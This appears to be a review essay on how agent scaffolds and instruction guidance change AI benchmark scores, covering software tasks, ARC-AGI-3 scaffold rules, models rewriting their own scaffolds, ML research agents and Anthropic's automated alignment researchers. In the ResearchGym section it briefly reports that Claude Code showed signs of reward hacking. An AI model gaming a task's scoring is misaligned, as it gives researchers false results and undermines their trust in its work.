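Other studies disagree about this. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on bug repairs fell from about six points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular with DeepSeek models, where OpenCode helped little with R1, more with V3 and V3.1, and hardly at all with V4-Pro. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, note that the same study found the opposite trend on open-ended work in code repositories, where stronger models gained more from the elaborate scaffold.

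*From Question Answering to Task Completion* also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. On software tasks, scores ranged over 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the older model's range covers six scaffolds and the newer models' only three, and a smaller set usually has a smaller range.

Wang and Huang's own experiment shows how easily a false trend can arise. They ran five scaffolds with four small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the models could reliably produce, so its scores stayed low while the other scaffolds' scores rose, and the gap appeared to grow with model size. At the top of the size range, two scaffolds had perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, which left less room for a difference and made the gap appear to shrink.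 Wang and Huang conclude that their data cannot settle the question. A similar ceiling might explain Starace's small gaps at Level 1, where the three strongest models scored between 79% and 85% in every scaffold.

The choice of scaffold still has large effects on newer models' scores. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi. GPT-6 Astra did best in Pi, with 60%, and worst in OpenHands, with 49%.

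Part of the explanation is how the scaffolds handle stuck commands and repeated failures. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so one that never finishes can block the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands has a default limit, but it also ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which ended 48 Kimi K3 runs across three benchmarks. A scaffold therefore matters less to a model that already does what the scaffold would do for it, and a model's general capability only roughly predicts whether it does.

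### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

In Starace's Level 2 results, with the hit runs removed, the top-scoring model changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with plan-then-execute. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku fifth in every scaffold. The top scores were close enough for chance to explain some of the changes in leader, and Opus loses its lead if the hit runs count as wrong.

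Starace cites *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) as evidence that rankings remain stable. Ndzomga used results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, to see whether testers could save money by running fewer tasks. The main method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. To test this method on an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents with other scaffolds, then compared how agents with the unfamiliar scaffold ranked on those tasks and on the full benchmark.

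With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Kendall's τ was 0.80, which means 90% of pairs were in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, capturing 90% of the variation between agents when the scaffolds were familiar but only 65% when the scaffold was new.

This is useful for making leaderboards cheaper, but it does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga ranked the same agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, on the smaller set of tasks and on the full set. Some agreement was inevitable because the full set includes the smaller one, which on GAIA contained 82 of the 165 tasks. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each.

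Hardy and colleagues addressed the question more directly, using much of the same leaderboard data to estimate how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, to 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they operate websites. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.58), but it fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that, on that benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct.

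Li and colleagues found a larger reversal. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by eight points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in Pi. The eight-point lead is only five tasks and could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the 38-point swing between the two scaffolds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse model rankings within a benchmark. Testing in one scaffold is probably enough to rank models as far apart as Haiku and GPT-5.5, but ranking the leading models requires testing in several.

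## ARC-AGI-3: scaffolds built for the test

Starace tested general-purpose scaffolds. When a scaffold is written for one test, its designer may already have worked out part of the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for general intelligence, has faced this problem since it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in March 2026. Its official ranking excludes scaffolds written for the games. It is still unclear which scaffold is fair, however, because the same model's scores have differed by about 80 points between two general-purpose ones.

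### The games and the scoring

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player sees the grid and presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

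*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the games, FT09. Small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. A GAIA question states what to find, but an FT09 player has to discover the goal. That goal is still fixed in advance, so the player never has to decide which problem is worth solving.

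ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²

The baseline is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. Unfinished levels count as zero. In a game with five levels, a player who completes the first three at the human baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. A player who completes all five with twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%.

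Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, run code or try out plans in its own simulation of the game without lowering its score. A scaffold that provides tools for this can therefore help a lot. The human testers had no such tools.

### Why ARC Prize excludes scaffolds written for the games

The official ranking excludes scaffolds designed around particular public games or given strategies for this kind of game in general. In an extreme example, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for the test, and compares the model to a person who takes a test without a briefing. Official scores therefore come from 55 semi-private games, which model providers can see only if they agree not to keep the data. Other systems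 can appear on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported and come from the public games.

The technical report supports the rule with results from a scaffold from Duke University, which lets a model run Python code to search the record of its moves. The Duke team developed it for three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

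The foundation concludes that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 was not one of the three development games either, so these two results show only that the gain carried over to one new game but not to the other. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and control the game, so something else caused its score of zero without the scaffold.

Entrants to ARC Prize's Kaggle competition had similar trouble with transfer. One prize winner found that results on public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, according to ARC Prize, and the winning entry's best run had all its extra components switched off.

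### How a minimal scaffold lowered scores

The foundation said its official setup used no harness, but some software still had to control what the model saw on each turn. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that this software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

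OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but neither setting contains any advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings if they are available to all users and testers report them along with the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now publishes results under two labels. The Standard scaffold is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for managing context.

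The difference was very large for GPT-6 Astra, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

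Reasoning effort greatly affects this model's scores with the Standard scaffold but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. A tester who used only the Standard scaffold would see only the large effect. ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so the small differences in the Adapter column may be chance.

Confusing the two conditions can badly distort a comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison used Astra's score with the Adapter (99.9%) and Sol's score with the Standard scaffold (7.8%). With the Standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7%.

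The two conditions also measure slightly different abilities. With the Standard scaffold, the model must decide what will be worth remembering, and a bad decision can ruin the rest of the game. The Adapter handles much of that decision, but the model must still explore, infer the goal and plan.

### The best scores in December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, no model the foundation listed scored above 0.5%. The table gives the best scores since then. The competition result and both official scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Lehmann and Vahdati cite the score on the public games.

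| Scaffold | Games | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Written by researchers for these games | Public | 100% (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Competition entries that run offline | Fully private | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard scaffold but by only 2.5 with the Adapter, so the Standard scaffold still separates models that the Adapter no longer does. Rows that use different sets of games are not directly comparable. The public games are easier than the private ones according to the technical report, but harder than the semi-private set according to ARC Prize's current testing policy.

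### When the model writes the scaffold

ARC Prize objects to reasoning that people put into a scaffold, but if the model writes the software itself, the reasoning is its own. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which the model can write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, nobody told Astra which tools it would need. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

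Lehmann, of Amazon and TU Dresden, and Vahdati, of the University of Hannover, tested whether models can also write a reusable scaffold and improve it. (Lehmann did the work outside Amazon.) The procedure had five steps:

1. A model working in OpenCode received a nearly empty folder and wrote a program that plays the games by calling the same model.
2. The researchers' software checked that the program ran on two development games, and the model could repair it up to ten times.
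3. The program played five development games. The model then received the code, the records of play, the scores and the costs, and could rewrite anything or leave it alone.
4. The new version played the same five games, and the model had a second chance to revise.
5. All three versions played 20 held-out games.

The researchers ran nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each, which produced 27 series of scaffolds.

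| Games | Average score before revision | Average gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.13 | 8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | 2.80 |

The held-out gain was a third of the development gain, and its 95% interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35 points. The study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more, so the revisions may have had a useful average benefit or none. The evidence that development scores exaggerated the improvement is stronger. The development gain was 5.62 points larger than the held-out gain, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

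Individual revisions could raise or lower a scaffold's score a lot. One of Sol's scaffolds rose from 29 to 54 on the held-out games after a revision to how it budgeted moves and used memory. Another fell from 44 to 22 over two revisions that cut its cost per game from $31 to $7.

The models could keep the existing version, but in 54 revisions they never did. If they had always returned to the version with the best development score, the average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and five series would have got worse instead of 12. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, it suggests that the models had useful evidence about when to stop and did not use it.

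The models were also worse than people at designing scaffolds. Claude Opus 5's final scaffolds, written at its extra-high effort setting, averaged 39.95 on the held-out games. In Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and others developed for ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 100 on every public game. Tycho keeps a complete record of play, and its reported totals imply at least 600 model calls per game. Opus 5's own scaffolds relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times. But the comparison favours Tycho because its developers used all the public games to choose its final design.

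A low score in this study could mean that a model designed a bad scaffold or played badly. To separate the two, Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play using scaffolds written by others. Scaffolds by Sol did not help two weaker models, Terra and Luna, so those models were limited by how they played. Scaffolds by Claude Sonnet scored close to zero even when Sol played, so Sonnet was limited by how it designed scaffolds.

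### Larger gains on Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger improvements. Nine models each rewrote a scaffold that started as little more than a command line, using feedback from 160 development tasks. One separate model then used all the finished scaffolds on 448 held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold raised the average score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 achieved with a human-built scaffold.

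Most of that 16.6-point gain came from search tasks. The overall score averages five benchmarks, two of which involve search, and the search score rose by 32.8 points. Search therefore contributed about 13 points (2 × 32.8 ÷ 5). The starting scaffold had no dedicated web tools, so much of this gain probably came from adding ways to search and read web pages. On office tasks, Sol's scaffold gained only 3.2 points.

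Huang and colleagues also counted the whole improvement from a bare starting point, while Lehmann and Vahdati counted only what revision added to a scaffold the model had already built. Evo-Bench's held-out tasks come from the same five benchmarks as its development tasks, whereas ARC Prize designs every game to be unlike the others. Huang and colleagues dropped 397 of 2,329 candidate tasks because better scaffolds did not tend to score higher on them, then favoured the remaining tasks whose scores depended most on scaffold quality. Their result shows that models can write useful scaffolds, but the gain would probably be smaller on tasks that weren't selected this way.

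Revision was unreliable here too. The models found good designs early and then often made changes that lowered the score. The scaffolds also improved results for several other models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families.

### Whose reasoning the score reflects

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 100% in Tycho. OpenAI can fairly credit the first increase to the model, because the settings only let it use its own earlier thinking. Tycho's advantage is harder to attribute because its designers had studied the games, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the strategy was theirs. Expert hints in a circle-packing prompt create the same uncertainty on a smaller scale.

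OpenAI's argument that tests should match real use is strongest for general features such as memory. People use models with retained reasoning, so a test that removes it can seriously underestimate the performance they will get. But hardly anyone uses a scaffold written for ARC-AGI-3 games, so the argument doesn't justify including one. The argument also supports testing each model in its developer's own software, which makes it harder to tell whether a result is due to the model or the software.

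Having the model build the scaffold avoids the problem of human strategies, provided the model does so without seeing the test games. But Lehmann and Vahdati's scores then measure software design as well as play, so a model that explores and plans well can still score badly because it wrote poor software.

The strongest models may no longer need a special scaffold for these games. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with scaffolds it wrote itself, and 99.9 on the semi-private games with only the Provider Adapter. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had predicted that developers would build the most general ideas from outside scaffolds into their own products, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning.

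## Machine-learning research tasks with more and less guidance

People who write a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 can build their own strategy for the games into it. In machine-learning research, a page of instructions can pass on just as much strategy, for example by listing known methods or giving a hint. Several studies gave agents research tasks with different amounts of this guidance. In the most detailed comparison, guidance changed what the agent tried much more clearly than it changed the average score.

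### Selecting training data under five sets of instructions

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An agent could select up to 10,000 of about 665,000 examples. The researchers' software trained the model on the selection, always with the same settings, and returned its average score on eight benchmarks. Each session allowed ten attempts. The model scored 28.8 before this training, 37.1 after training on all the examples, and an average of 31.9 after training on random selections of 10,000.

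Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, did three sessions under each of five sets of instructions:

- **Open:** the goal, the rules and the commands for training and testing.
- **Strategy list:** the same, plus a list of general approaches, such as removing duplicates or balancing sources.
- **Optional papers:** the same as the open version, plus summaries of published methods to use when helpful.
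- **Required research:** before each attempt, the agent had to write down an observation backed by evidence, a hypothesis and a minimal change.
- **Required adaptation:** for each attempt, the agent had to pick a published method from the summaries, explain why it applied and turn it into code.

The last two also banned a list of approaches the researchers considered shallow. A session's score is that of its best attempt. The last two columns give the share of attempts that Claude Opus 4.7 labelled as moving to a new type of approach and the share it labelled as making only a weakly justified local change.

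| Instructions | Average score | Lowest and highest session | New approach | Shallow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 33.7 | 32.5, 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| Strategy list | 33.8 | 33.7, 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional papers | 33.6 | 33.4, 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Required research | 32.9 | 32.5, 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Required adaptation | 34.0 | 32.6, 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

Required adaptation more than doubled the share of new approaches but raised the average score by only 0.3 points. The agent's behaviour changed partly because it was following instructions to rotate between categories of method.

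The conditions also separate knowledge of methods from an obligation to justify each step. Optional papers added only knowledge and hardly changed the average, while required research added only the obligation and lowered the average by 0.8 points. Required adaptation combined the two and had the highest average. Codex with GPT-5.4, run for one session per condition, showed the same order, with 34.3 for required adaptation, 33.5 for open instructions and 33.0 for required research. Kang and colleagues caution that the strict conditions each bundle several rules, so the results don't show which rule mattered.

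The agent had its best session under the strictest instructions. Its first five adapted methods all scored slightly below a random selection. It then measured how badly the untrained model predicted each of 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the largest errors, which scored 33.7. Three attempts later, it also removed examples whose answers had extreme errors, since these were probably garbled, and reached 34.9. That beat ICONS, a published selection method that scored 34.5 with ten times as many examples. In an open session that the paper describes in detail, the agent reached 33.7 mostly by adjusting how many examples came from each source.

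Three sessions per condition are too few to establish a difference of 0.3 points. In one session, the score fell from 33.1 to 32.3 when the agent drew a new random sample with the same proportions. The agents also picked their best attempts using the same eight benchmarks that determined the final score, so every figure includes some luck. The figures for open instructions also contain an error, because three sessions with a lowest score of 32.5 and a highest of 34.0 cannot average more than 33.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse than Opus 4.7 in most of Starace's GAIA tests, reached 34.2 here with open instructions, more than Opus averaged under any instructions.

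The evidence for the method the agent found is stronger. In that session, all four selections that favoured large errors scored at least 33.7, while the other six scored about 32 or less.

### Reporting a ladder of guidance

Kang and colleagues argue that researchers should describe a scaffold as carefully as the model, because the same model can look like a different system under different guidance. Opus 4.7 mostly adjusted the proportions of a data mixture in the open sessions, but it turned published papers into working selection methods in the required-adaptation sessions. Kang and colleagues exaggerate the contrast when they write that weak scaffolds produced plans and strong ones produced valid data selections, since the open sessions produced valid selections too.

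The paper proposes that testers report results at several levels of guidance, which it calls a scaffold-strength ladder:

1. an open instruction
2. a broad prompt
3. a list of skills
4. a skill card that the agent can execute
5. a scripted pipeline

The experiment covers roughly the first three levels. Required adaptation falls between the third and fourth levels because the summaries outlined each procedure but contained no code. Nobody ran the scripted pipeline, so the study cannot show how much the model's own choices contributed to the best score.

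Required research does not fit naturally on this ladder. It imposed a strict procedure but supplied no methods, and it had the lowest average. Testers who use the ladder should therefore report separately what the agent was told about possible solutions and what procedure it had to follow.

### AutoExperiment: fixed steps or free interaction

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed procedure with a free agent a year earlier, using models that are long out of date. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, hides parts of the code for four published machine-learning papers. The agent receives the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the correct values.

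The fixed version follows Agentless, the bug-repair pipeline described in the first section. It retrieves relevant text and code, has the model fill in the missing function, and runs the experiment. In the free version, the model chooses its own actions, up to 50. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Fixed steps | Free interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 33.3% |

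GPT-4o's gain is far too large to be luck, but o3-mini's may be only two tasks, since its percentages match 10 and 12 successes out of 36. GPT-4o's two scores may not cover the same tasks, because 8.3% fits 3 of 36 tasks, while 35.3% fits 30 of the benchmark's full 85.

Much of the advantage probably came from debugging. The free agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, but 29.1% of runs went from a crash to working code and 18.6% to correct code. The fixed pipeline had no step for repairing crashes. A designer could add a repair step without giving the model any control over strategy, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing a strategy from the benefit of being able to fix failed code.

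AutoExperiment can also reduce guidance by hiding more code. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 35.3% with one function missing to 8.5% with two. Most of that drop is expected because the agent has to get two functions right instead of one. If it had an independent 35.3% chance of getting each function right, it would get both right 0.353² = 12.5% of the time. Only the four-point difference between 12.5% and 8.5% suggests that larger gaps in the code are harder in themselves.

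### ResearchGym: the whole method is missing

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five machine-learning papers from 2025 conferences and withheld each paper's entire method. They gave agents the data, the evaluation code and the older methods that each paper had improved on, and the agents had to invent and test a better method. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, such as applying the new method to another dataset, and each task has one main sub-task.

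The main agent was GPT-5 in a ReAct loop, with three runs per task and a budget of $10 and 12 hours per run. It completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average and beat the strongest older method on the main sub-task in only 1 of 15 runs. That run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the older method and 0.463 for the withheld one. Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours, but the results did not improve.

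The evaluation also included Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and a further condition in which GPT-5 received a hint. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent matched the withheld method, and a run without a valid result on the main sub-task counts as zero.

| Setup | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 with a hint | 0.53 | 56.2% |
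| Claude Code | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

Garikaparthi and colleagues report similar bottlenecks in all the agents, although Codex was good at debugging and Claude Code showed signs of reward hacking. Neither product matched the withheld method on any task. Both had twice as much money and time as the other agents and used different models, so the table cannot isolate the effect of their scaffolds.

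The hint was a short description of the withheld method's main idea, without code or settings. It did not solve the problem, which suggests that the agent had not failed only because it lacked good ideas. On a task about training agents with generated experience, the agent restated the method correctly in its plan, but its program never generated any data. The agent scored about 2% of what the withheld method achieved. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than having one.

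The hint may still have helped. The completion rate doubled, and the score on a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for the best of three ordinary runs. The size of the benefit is uncertain because results were very erratic and there seems to have been one hinted run per task.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models, so the 1-in-15 result shows what agents could do around the start of 2026 and can't be used to estimate the success rate of current ones.

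### How a scaffold changes the variety of ideas

The ResearchGym agents could propose any method but tended to propose the same one. In more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing important weights, though the methods had different names. An open instruction therefore allows a model to explore but does not ensure that it will.

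*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studied variety on a much larger scale, using 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from Kaggle competitions. All its scaffolds were search loops related to AIDE, the tree search from the AutoAssumption comparison. AIDE prompts the model to write a few first drafts, debug programs that fail, and otherwise improve the best working program (*MLE-World*, 2026). The model supplies the ideas and code, and the scaffold chooses the next operation.

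Even within this family, the scaffold affected what the model proposed. With OpenAI's o3 in AIDE, two types of model, decision-tree ensembles and convolutional networks, made up 70% of the first drafts. In a related scaffold called AIRA-Greedy, it took four types to reach 68%. The researchers measured variety as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of drafts that use model type i. Two equally common types give H = 1, and four equally common types give H = 2. Across runs, entropy correlated with the share of tasks on which the agent would have won a Kaggle medal (r = 0.57). But the stronger models also had more varied ideas, so the correlation alone cannot show that variety helps.

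The researchers therefore kept the same model, DeepSeek R1, and changed how varied its ideas were. They altered the AIRA prompts, which normally ask for different ideas and increasing complexity, to ask for similar ideas. On 22 tasks with ten runs each, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in AIRA-Greedy and from 47.0% to 38.6% in a version with a different tree search.

About half of the fall came from two tasks on converting written text to its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompts kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety helped on these tasks because it made agents more likely to try something they could implement. The experiment shows that asking for similar ideas does harm, but not that asking for more variety than usual would help. Testers can also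 create variety themselves by assigning directions to agents, as Anthropic did with its automated alignment researchers.

### The case for strict rules

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, favour structure because of what went wrong without it. They gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time to design an unusual kind of image classifier. Earlier, unstructured attempts had failed in ways that led them to adopt four rules:

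1. Run one experiment at a time.
2. Keep a change if it beats the best design so far, and otherwise undo it.
3. Record every experiment in a log with a fixed format, and read the log at the start of each session.
4. Stop after submitting a job, and wait for a signal that it has finished.

Some rules dealt with basic mistakes. The agent had sometimes treated a task as finished once it submitted the job, and had mistaken queued jobs for running ones. Under the rules, it completed roughly 100 experiments and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 69.7% to 96.6%. One early change produced about 80% of that gain.

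The second rule is the greedy rule from the comparison of search loops, applied to an agent. It prevents the agent from returning to an earlier design, developing two designs side by side or combining two changes that failed separately. It also doesn't account for chance. The agent kept one change that improved accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in a test set of 10,000.

Progress eventually stalled. In one stretch of 29 experiments, only six succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points. Late in the project, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" but then proposed another variation on its current design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own rule, although the agent also avoided bold ideas after a failure when the rules allowed them. A tester who saw only the proposals might instead call the model unimaginative.

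The researchers' best evidence comes from letting the agent search the literature, authorising changes to the code and asking for new mechanisms. With the same model, the share of experiments that changed the code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%, but the success rate only rose from 36% to 38%. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the results can't show which one mattered.

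This was a single run with no comparison group, and the paper gives no scores for the unstructured attempts. The run is good evidence that rules can prevent practical errors in long projects, but it cannot show whether looser rules would have led to a better design.

### Discovering a method and executing one

Kang and colleagues distinguish open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily guided tasks, which test whether it can execute and adapt one. This distinction applies to all of these studies. A high score on a guided task is not evidence that the agent can discover a method. A low score on an open task could mean that the agent had no good idea or that it failed to make a good idea work.

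The obvious way to tell these apart is to supply agents with ideas, and the results are mixed. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) found that ideas from people or from another AI system did not consistently improve agents' scores on research challenges. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) got better results on MLE-bench by having one model propose strategies and another write the code. The coding model mostly requested help after submitting a first working solution, so the advice could be based on results. That may be why it was more useful than an idea supplied at the start.

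A simple model shows when a hint can be informative. Let d be the chance that an agent finds a good method and e the chance that it makes a good method work. Then

success on the open task = d × e

success with the method supplied = e

Dividing the success rate on open tasks by e, the success rate when the agent is told the method, gives d, the rate at which it finds a good method itself. If an agent succeeds on 20% of open tasks and on 80% when told the method, it finds a good method about a quarter of the time. In ResearchGym, no hinted run beat the older methods, so the estimate of e is zero and d can't be calculated. The hinted runs showed that the agent had a problem with execution, but not whether it was also bad at discovery.

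The model also assumes that the agent can execute the supplied method as easily as one it would have found itself, which ResearchGym's one success gives reason to doubt. GPT-5 beat the withheld method on the time-series task without a hint, but it produced no valid result on the main part of that task when given the hint.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect ideas and planning to matter more as models get better at writing code. In the terms of this model, e would approach 1, and the score on an open task would measure discovery more directly.

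## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the MLE-bench experiments, agents did worse when their prompts asked for similar ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic instead assigned each of nine research agents a different starting direction. It gave them no workflow and let them share their findings. The agents far outscored a human baseline on one problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. This is some evidence that a little direction helps a group of otherwise free agents. The researchers also claimed that a prescribed workflow makes such agents worse, but published no numbers to support this.

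### The performance gap recovered

The problem comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and nobody can run that experiment yet. Burns and colleagues proposed a substitute in which a weak model supervises a strong one:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance, W.
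2. The small model labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on these labels. The larger model's accuracy is S.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, C.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. If it reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

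In the original experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with an improved training method. Results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic chose this harder kind of task for its agents.

### Nine agents and two people

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated workspace and could train models, submit predictions for scoring, and read the other agents' findings and code. The researchers gave the agents deliberately vague starting directions. One agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data,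 according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the study's authors had earlier spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23.

For the human baseline, two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They spent that time tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents beat this modest baseline by a wide margin, but that doesn't show they would beat researchers who had the same freedom and time.

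One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, represents each training example by numbers taken from inside the strong model. It checks whether the weak model's label can be predicted from those numbers and whether similar examples have the same label. The student trains only on the half of the examples that score best on these and two related checks. Wen and colleagues considered this idea alien, and report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

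The agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the rest. Later in the experiment, scores kept rising while the methods barely grew more complex. The agents therefore made several of the decisions that a fixed loop takes away, including which experiments to run and which ideas to drop. People still framed the problem by choosing the models, the data and the score.

### The claim about prescribed workflows

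Anthropic states that giving its agents too much structure "hurt their progress badly". The structured workflow required them to propose ideas, make a plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. A measured comparison of agents with and without this workflow would be useful, because it would change the agents' freedom while keeping the model and task the same.

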